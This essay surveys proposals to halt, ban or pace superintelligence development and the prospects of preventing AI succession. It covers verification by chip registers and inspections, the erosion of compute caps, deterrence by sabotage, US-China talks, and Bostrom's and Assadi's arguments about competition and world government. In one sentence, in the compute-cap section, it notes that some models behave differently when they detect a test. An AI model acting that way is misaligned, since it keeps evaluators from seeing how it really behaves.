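A halt that lasted for years would need rival governments to agree, and each would want proof that the others had stopped too. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and AI companies have made several proposals that differ widely in how much development they would stop. A ban would forbid superintelligence indefinitely, a conditional halt would forbid it until certain conditions were met, and a coordinated slowdown would let everyone continue, but only at an agreed pace.

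### What each proposal would stop

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, reads this as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause campaigners requested in 2023.

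Taken literally, it is a conditional halt. But nobody has settled who would judge the consensus or how much public support is enough, so the halt could last five years or for ever.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt, written by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered, monitored building. People could keep using existing AI.

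The limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch estimates GPT-4 took to train. MIRI's team describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, argue for a treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country kept building a forbidden data centre after repeated warnings, they think other countries should bomb it, even if the builder had nuclear weapons. They suggest that the extra time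 could be used to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem. A halt on AI might then hasten succession by enhanced humans.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow systems that lack at least one of the three. He proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. His proposal is the closest of these to a plain ban, but his training limit is a thousand times MIRI's.

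Employees of AI companies have asked for less than a halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the central request, that the American government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter leaves open when to use those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

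Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though progress would still seem fast. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed three steps in his September essay. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

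### Is slowing down enough?

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with more detail. Diario TI reports that he wants a law under which regulators could block a training run, a release or a company's internal use of a model. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Safety work would be exempt. In the meantime Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, and it has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

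Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurd. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop the car rather than slow down a little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI is improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei proposes. Even that is an upper limit on the delay, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait.

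Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei's strategy only makes sense if competent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In that case, a few extra months per model might be worthwhile, but a slower schedule would not change the outcome if safety requires a scientific breakthrough that nobody knows how to make.

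OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach on the same day. Business Standard reports that they want society to limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. Their approach would allow superintelligence but try to keep it within reach of human understanding.

### How would anyone check?

The chip supply chain is the natural place for inspectors to start, because so few companies make the best chips or the machines that print them. Governments already license exports of both. But American controls are meant to keep those chips from China, while a treaty would need China as a member. China also makes AI chips on older machines, so inspectors would have to count the chips made in China as well as those it imports.

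A register would then list each chip's owner and location. No international register exists, but engineers have a prototype for checking where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 km away. In 2025 Nvidia developed location software that its customers could choose to install. A treaty would have to make something similar compulsory and hard to tamper with.

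The harder problem is the chips that companies sold before anyone was counting. Suppose the world has 15 million chips as powerful as an H100 and the register misses 1% of them, or 150,000. A country holding all of the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks, with each chip running at 40% of its top speed. That number of chips is close to the middle estimate of how many AI chips smugglers took into China in 2024 alone.

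Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and inspectors rerun short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints match. They could check a random sample of chips. If 1% of the registered chips were secretly used for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

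This kind of verification is still only a proposal, and nobody has shown that it would work against a state trying to cheat. Modern training methods make it harder, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Capability can also rise without further training if a company lets a finished model use more computation on each answer. No government would readily let foreign inspectors into a data centre that its army uses. The inspections so far, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, happened because the company invited them.

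Satellites can observe data centres without the host country's consent. Analysts already use satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power large data centres consume. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes roughly 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 45 megawatts with cooling. A site that size is difficult to hide, although an image can't show what the chips are doing. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket. Satellites are therefore good for spotting today's largest projects but useless for detecting runs near MIRI's limit.

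The remaining way to detect a secret project is through its engineers, one of whom might talk. California already protects AI company employees who report dangers, and MIRI's draft would extend such protection internationally. The July letter suggests that many of these employees are worried enough to use it. But whistleblowing is much less effective in a state laboratory with screened staff. It would also work less well as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would know what was going on.

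In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance by combining six largely independent methods. Some are built into chips, some are attached to them and some rely on people. The researchers also note that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

Combining weak detection methods can greatly increase the chance of exposing a secret project. Suppose each of four methods had a 40% chance of exposing one within a year. If they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In practice they would often fail together, since a state that put its data centre under a mountain and staffed it with soldiers would defeat several at once. Even 87% might not be enough, because in one of Katzke and Futerman's examples a state needed to be more than 90%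 confident in its rival before it would hold back.

### How long would a compute cap work?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year. This is the main technical problem with such a cap, and even perfect inspection would not solve it.

Suppose governments cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ today. The cap is then safe by a factor of 100. If better algorithms divide the computing power required by g each year, the capability fits under the cap after

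years = ln(100)/ln(g)

At g = 3 that is 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years.

Estimates of g range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given score at predicting text had halved about every eight months, which is close to 3-fold a year. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, suggests about 6-fold. In a rough analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team got about 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the method.

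| Yearly improvement | Source | Years until the cap fails | Years if research runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Epoch | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | Scher, lower figure | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | Scher, higher figure | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These rates all come from years when companies were spending more and more on computing power, and a cap would change that. Researchers test new methods by training models, and the benefits of some methods only appear in large ones. If nobody could run large experiments, researchers would miss some improvements and find others later. The last column shows what happens if progress runs at half its former speed.

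Scher's figures probably overstate the danger for a related reason. He measures how quickly smaller models catch up with what a larger model could already do, and developers often achieve this partly by training the smaller model on the larger one's answers. If no new large models were built, developers could still use the existing ones, but they would eventually run out of better answers to copy.

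AI could, however, make the cap fail sooner. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research on algorithms, as METR thinks it may have doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, a 3-fold yearly improvement would become 9-fold and the cap would fail after 2.1 years.

This is why some drafts restrict research as well as training. MIRI's would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish more efficient AI methods. American law offers a partial precedent, since it has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment somebody thinks of them. But few people design nuclear weapons, while many thousands work on machine learning, often on methods that would be just as useful in medicine. Research is also harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, which they can count.

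Governments could instead keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to police smaller and smaller machines. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a single H100 about seven weeks in ten years' time. At 16-fold a year, it would take about four years to reach that point. Either trend could end sooner, and the capability may require some minimum amount of computing, though nobody knows how much.

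Amodei prefers to avoid the problem by regulating capability directly. Diario TI reports that he would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and that he gives no figures. Such thresholds wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improved. But regulators can't test a model's capabilities until a version of it exists, whereas they can count chips before training starts. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A treaty would probably need limits on both computing power and capability.

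### What would happen to a cheat?

Detection deters countries only if a penalty follows. In the earlier example, North, the optimistic country, expected to gain 4.5 by building alone. If it had a 30% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be more than 15 to deter it, or more than 1.5 times the value of winning.

Sanctions could reach that level for a country that depends on imported chips, because the treaty's members could stop selling to it. They would do much less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or to China, which is building its own chip industry. Sanctions also didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and North Korea is much poorer and more isolated than either country.

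In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang propose a harsher threat. They expect that if a state sees a rival nearing a decisive advantage in AI, it will sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying, move on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek such an advantage. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it roughly describes the world already.

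The proposal is attractive because it needs no treaty and no trust. It also includes ways to make the arrangement more stable, such as building data centres far from cities and stating in advance which kinds of project would provoke which kinds of sabotage.

Critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards. To stop a rival from building superintelligence, a state would have to attack first, guessing how close the rival is to a threshold that nobody has defined. RAND Corporation analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned in 2025 whether states would know enough about each other's progress and whether sabotage would do enough lasting damage. A company can keep copies of its model in several places, so bombing one data centre would leave the others running.

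The damage may also be short-lived or counterproductive. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding the secret nuclear programme that inspectors later missed. A government that lost its most valuable data centres might also retaliate, possibly against a nuclear power.

The threat of sabotage therefore seems most useful as a backstop for a treaty. If both sides have agreed on a limit and have inspectors in place, an attack is less likely to rest on a misunderstanding. Relying on the threat without an agreement would be frightening. It would also stop only projects that look decisive, so companies could keep making gradual progress until somebody misjudged how much would trigger an attack.

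### Where the governments stand

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold regular talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two governments also planned a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably hire technical staff to pass them on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government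 had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety measures but didn't discuss what "minimum" means. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on his return, again without details.

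The most specific result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This limits how armies use AI but does not restrict what AI companies train. It would also be hard to verify, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a general had considered a machine's suggestions or simply approved them all.

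None of this commits either country to slow down, and Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want to. In September he said that both countries opposed guardrails and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he still rejected strong rules on superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened the limits on China's access to AI chips. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead.

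Still, Trump went from opposing guardrails to announcing some within two months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules* quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington, which wants the two countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The next test is Trump and Xi's meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

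The public seems keener on restraint than either government. In an October 2025 poll of American adults, quoted by a commenter under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the gap is large. It is less clear how many people would base their vote on the issue. KJZZ reports that in the November midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, partly because of noise and pollution.

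### Would a halt be futile or harmful?

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither viable nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to the treaties described here, which would bind China too. A defender of Amodei would say that China might sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

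A state that cheats on a treaty is worse off than a rival in an open race, because it has to work in secret and with fewer chips. The countries that complied would still have their chips and engineers, so they could resume development once they discovered the cheating. But they might discover it too late. If AI sharply speeds up its own development, a secret project might need only a short lead to stay ahead, and the countries that complied would have given up any lead they had.

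A more serious drawback is that people would go without the benefits of more capable AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt of even a few years would lead to a very large number of preventable deaths. Supporters of a halt answer that narrow systems could still do much of this work. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took far less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This answer is reasonable for some problems, but a general AI scientist would presumably do more, and many patients don't have years to wait. Whether a halt is worth these losses depends on how likely a disaster is and how much a delay would reduce the risk.

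Enforcement has its own dangers. An agency that can inspect any data centre and forbid research would have a great deal of power, which a government could use to spy on rivals or protect favoured companies. With a limit of 16 H100s, inspections would affect almost nobody, since hardly any household or small business owns that many. But if better algorithms forced the agency to keep lowering the limit, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. A halt of a few years could probably avoid this.

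## What would it take to prevent succession for good?

Preventing succession for good would require people to restrain themselves for as long as humanity exists, even though anyone who stopped might gain a large advantage. A treaty that held for twenty years would only delay succession. Bostrom has argued that if competition pushes in a bad direction, independent states could not resist it for long.

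### Two futures that nobody would choose

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two futures in which technology keeps improving and no catastrophe strikes, yet most of what people value disappears. In the first, people upload their minds, and the uploads rent mental skills instead of keeping their own. An upload that seldom does sums can hire an arithmetic module, and later modules for language and even for decisions about its own life. Some uploads may enjoy doing everything themselves, but those that hire modules are more efficient, so they earn more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised modules that trade with one another. None of them may be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth they produce.

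In the second future the workers are still conscious, but they have no time for jokes, music or friendship. A taste for these things helped people's ancestors survive and have children, but it might be a handicap in an economy that rewards endless dull work.

Play might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom doubts it, because future minds could hire an auditor to inspect their abilities directly, which would use fewer resources than a display.

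He also thinks present prosperity is a poor guide to the future. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. That was possible partly because people want fewer children than they could support, and because children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once, so their numbers might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall towards subsistence.

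Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition tends toward either future, and he asks what people could do if it did. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a talk from the Foresight Institute, disputes that premise. It compares the evolution of AI to dog breeding and argues that people can select for helpful and peaceful systems even in a highly competitive race. It grants that AIs could become very dangerous if they went "feral" and evolved blindly. The comparison works while people do the selecting, but in Bostrom's scenarios the uploads compete on their own behalf and no one fills the breeder's role.

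### How a singleton would change what competition rewards

One response would be to stop ruthless minds from appearing at all. Uploads could check every copy against the original, so random mutation would be a minor problem. But minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities, and Bostrom points out that some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. Preventing all such minds from appearing might take a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

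His alternative is to change which kinds of mind prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their full range of interests. He prefers this to a ban because people could still outsource the tasks where it helps most.

Suppose a country has equal numbers of two kinds of upload, drudges and hobbyists. Drudges work all the time, and their population grows by 10% a year. Hobbyists take evenings off, and their population grows by 8%. At these invented rates, hobbyists would be about 1% of the population after 250 years. If the government taxed drudges and subsidised hobbyists from the start so that both grew by 9%, hobbyists would remain half the population for as long as the policy lasted.

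But suppose a neighbouring country of the same size has only drudges and no such tax. It grows by 10% a year while the first country grows by 9%, and after 500 years it is 96 times as large. The tax has protected the hobbyists from the drudges at home, but their country's share of the two countries' total has fallen to about 1%. If the first country sees this coming, it may drop the tax long before then.

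This is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A singleton has no rivals, so it can grow more slowly without being overtaken. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everybody helps to enforce, and it could leave people alone most of the time.

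In both of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads already run the world, so he is asking how to control successors, not how to prevent them. But his argument also applies to a permanent ban. If successors are more productive, a country that bans them is at the same disadvantage as the country with the tax.

Sutton begins his argument that succession is inevitable by noting that nobody is in charge of the world. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because human organisation has grown from bands of foragers to nation states and international bodies. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Wendt has gone further and called a world government "inevitable". Both forecasts are speculative, but so is the assumption that the world will always be divided.

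### Three ways to stop competitive pressure

Guive Assadi thinks a singleton is only one of several possibilities. His paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about the "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He doesn't assume such a future would be bad.

His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years most foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. Nobody recorded what people at the time wanted, and the world's foragers had no way to hold a vote on farming, but they would probably have rejected it.

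The farmers were ordinary humans, so this was an unchosen future without a succession. People could also choose a succession, for example if nearly everyone voted to hand the world over to uploaded descendants. Stopping competitive pressure would therefore give people a choice about succession, and they might choose to go ahead.

Assadi names three conditions that could each in principle stop competitive pressure. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban a practice everywhere, no matter how profitable it is.

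The second is strong coordination among independent parties. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They needed no police, because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had good reason to object. States might one day coordinate in a similar way with better tools. Assadi mentions treaties under which each member deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it cheats, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement.

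Building such machines together would require great care. In 2015 a programming contest asked people to write nuclear inspection software that looked trustworthy but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Some foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them for a long time. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi imagines a more violent version in which every country has a bomb that could destroy the world, so nobody dares to invade.

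Defensive advantage would do little to prevent succession, however. The Andaman Islanders kept their islands, but farmers took nearly all the good land elsewhere. A country with perfect defences could avoid conquest and stay human while successors in other countries, or in space, came to hold most of the world's resources.

### The lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

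P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if both of the others are missing)

Assadi leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones fail, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. At 70% each, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. To get it below 1%, a reader would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. This supports his point that only someone with confident beliefs about the far future can dismiss the possibility.

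The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing, which may be too strong. Countries today keep many customs and rules that seem to cost them money, and competition hasn't removed them. Assadi replies that technology has been changing too quickly for competition to remove them, but that it may do so when progress slows. If an evolutionary future were only 90% likely without the three conditions, the first figure would fall from 12.5% to about 11%.

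The numbers also hold only if humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. If there's a 20% chance that it does, 12.5% becomes 10%. But the true chance could be well above the bound, because even a world government might fail to restrain competition.

For succession, the third condition should be left out, since it protects only those who stay behind their defences. The chance that neither a world government nor strong coordination exists is then 25% in the first example and 9% in the second. In those cases nobody could enforce a permanent ban. In the remaining cases somebody could, but only if they wanted to and their power lasted.

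### How long is "for good"?

Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth can no longer support life. If that time is a billion years, the fraction is 0.1%.

The ban imagined earlier, with a constant 1% chance of collapse each year, has only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). For most planned bans, lasting even a much shorter time would be an achievement. The table shows how low the yearly chance of collapse would have to be for a ban to have better odds.

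| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No government's record could justify the lower rows. But the rate may not be constant, and assuming that it is could err in either direction.

The risk that a ban fails could rise as the forbidden technology gets cheaper. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every fifty years, the ban has about an 81% chance of surviving its first century but only a 1% chance of surviving three, compared with 5% for a ban with a constant risk of 1% a year. The enforcers may also get worse at their job. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that a world government might "rot", as old companies and legal systems do, because it would have no competitors to keep it effective.

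The risk of a ban failing could also decline over time, and if it declines fast enough, the ban may never fail. The first decades may be the hardest, because companies will still have the equipment and engineers will still remember how to use it. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technology might even make a singleton stable forever.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters. Suppose a ban's yearly risk of failing is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Its chance of lasting a millennium is the average of 0.004% and 90%, or about 45%. Averaging the two rates first, to get 0.505%, would give a chance of only 0.6%. So someone who is very unsure how fragile a ban would be shouldn't be certain that it will fail.

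The most promising way to keep the risk low may bring about something close to what it is meant to prevent. Assadi suggests that AI systems able to do almost all human work could preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely. They wouldn't age, and people could store spare copies and restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. But having a machine more capable than people enforce the world's laws and make its most important decisions would come very close to succession. A permanent ban on successors would need either a weaker machine that could do the same job or human institutions far more durable than any so far.

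### What if the guardian is bad?

A singleton strong enough to prevent succession for ever could also make its other policies permanent. Bostrom warns that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave or copy a better-run neighbour, and other states may overtake it, but none of this could happen under a bad singleton.

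The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument about tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter that Assadi quotes. Dictators have usually had to keep up with freer and more inventive rivals. A world dictatorship could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and could protect itself by following the simple rule "Avoid all change". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, adds that the example of freer countries helped bring down the Soviet bloc, and that a world tyranny's subjects would have no such example. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against even a milder world government.

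Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. In a 2008 post on the website Econlib, he quotes his own admission that such estimates involve a lot of guesswork. By his estimates, the single government that might prevent succession would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as it would be in a world that stayed divided.

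A gentler plan is the "long reflection", associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Once humanity had made itself safe from extinction, it would spend centuries or longer working out what it values before it did anything irreversible. Ord's examples of irreversible steps include improving human biology. Under this plan, humanity would put off succession for a very long time and then decide whether to allow it.

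Hanson attacks the plan in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that large irreversible changes are common and usually come from many small choices that add up over a few decades. To prevent them all, an authority would have to control far more of ordinary life than preventing a nuclear war would require, and it would deserve the name "world government". He adds that people would get used to a world that never changes, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. He makes much the same complaint in a 2026 post about committees that never end their pauses.

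In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker asks why people would ever want to stop if they managed to spend 10,000 years on philosophy together.

Hanson's objection is strong against a plan to stop every irreversible change. It is weaker against a ban on one technology, because society could keep changing in other ways. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times", though a permanent ban on successors would meet only the first of those limits.

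### Would a narrow ban be enough?

Ord wants binding international rules but not a world state. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he hopes for the "bare minimum" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* argues more generally that a problem can be too big for any one nation without requiring a world government. The treaty on CFCs supports this, since it covers the whole world without controlling who can run a newspaper or leave a country.

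A narrow ban on superintelligence could work in the same way while training a leading model takes a large data centre, because inspections would affect hardly anyone. This is a good answer to the fear of tyranny for as long as training requires a facility that large.

Narrow bans might not last long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world wants a ban to have a 90% chance of lasting a millennium. The chance of a breach must then stay below about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a hundred organisations could build the technology, each one's annual chance of secretly succeeding must be below one in a million. If a million people could build it on their own equipment, each one's must be below one in ten billion. Occasional inspections can't achieve that. The authorities would have to watch a million people closely or control what computers anyone may own, so the narrow ban would need most of the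 powers that people fear in a world government.

Governments could slow this change by also restricting chips and research, as some of the draft treaties would, but the ban would then cover more than one technology.

A permanent ban would also have to cover every route to a successor. If separate bans on AI, genetic enhancement, brain implants and uploading each had an independent 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the chance that all four lasted would be about 66%. The ban on genetic enhancement could withstand some failures, but a single failure might be enough to defeat a ban on AI or uploading.

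A narrow ban therefore looks workable while building a successor remains expensive and hard to hide, which could be decades if governments also restrain the supporting technology. After that, a ban would probably last only if enforcement improved as fast as the technology got cheaper, or if hardly anyone still wanted to break it.

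## Can governance steer what kind of successors appear?

A government that can't permanently prevent a technology may still change which version arrives first. In 2002 Bostrom called this differential technological development: speeding up protective or preferred technologies relative to dangerous ones. The idea circulated mostly within a small community until Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed it for policymakers in *Differential technology development*. Dafoe, one of those colleagues, thinks competition pushes societies to use what technology makes possible.

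*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) describes three kinds of technology that can reduce the danger from another technology. A safety technology makes the dangerous one less likely to go wrong, as monitoring software might for AI agents. A defensive technology, such as a tool that finds and repairs security flaws, protects people from it. A substitute, such as AlphaFold in one part of biology, does the same job with less risk.

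Governments can push from the supply side or the demand side. In clean energy, according to a report chapter from the European Commission (2022), research funding increases supply, while carbon prices and technology standards increase demand. Most of the same instruments could work for AI:

- Funding can pay for research that companies neglect, such as ways to inspect a model's goals.
- Procurement gives a new product its first customers. In 1963 the Apollo programme bought about 60% of America's integrated circuits.
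- A standard could require that a doctor be able to overrule any AI system a hospital uses.
- Liability for what unsupervised agents do would make supervision worth paying for.
- Publication norms can put the defence first. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public.

This requires telling protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, which is hard. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. Several of them worked on safety and wanted systems that did what people intended. The method later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the present race.

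Steering also needs a workable alternative and enough time to develop it before the rejected version becomes cheap. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

### How solar power became cheap

Drago and Sandbrink et al. both use clean energy as their model. Solar panels are the best-documented case. Bell Labs built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for years hardly anyone except satellite builders could afford one.

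Governments then bought solar panels, or paid others to buy them, long before the panels made commercial sense. The United States ordered them in batches from the mid-1970s. From 1994 Japan paid about half the cost of putting them on houses. In 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Chinese companies built huge factories to supply the German boom, and China later subsidised its own market.

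The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. After n doublings, then,

price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, there are about a thousand times as many panels, and each costs about 11% of the original price. In 2019 dollars, the price of a watt of capacity fell from about $106 in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019.

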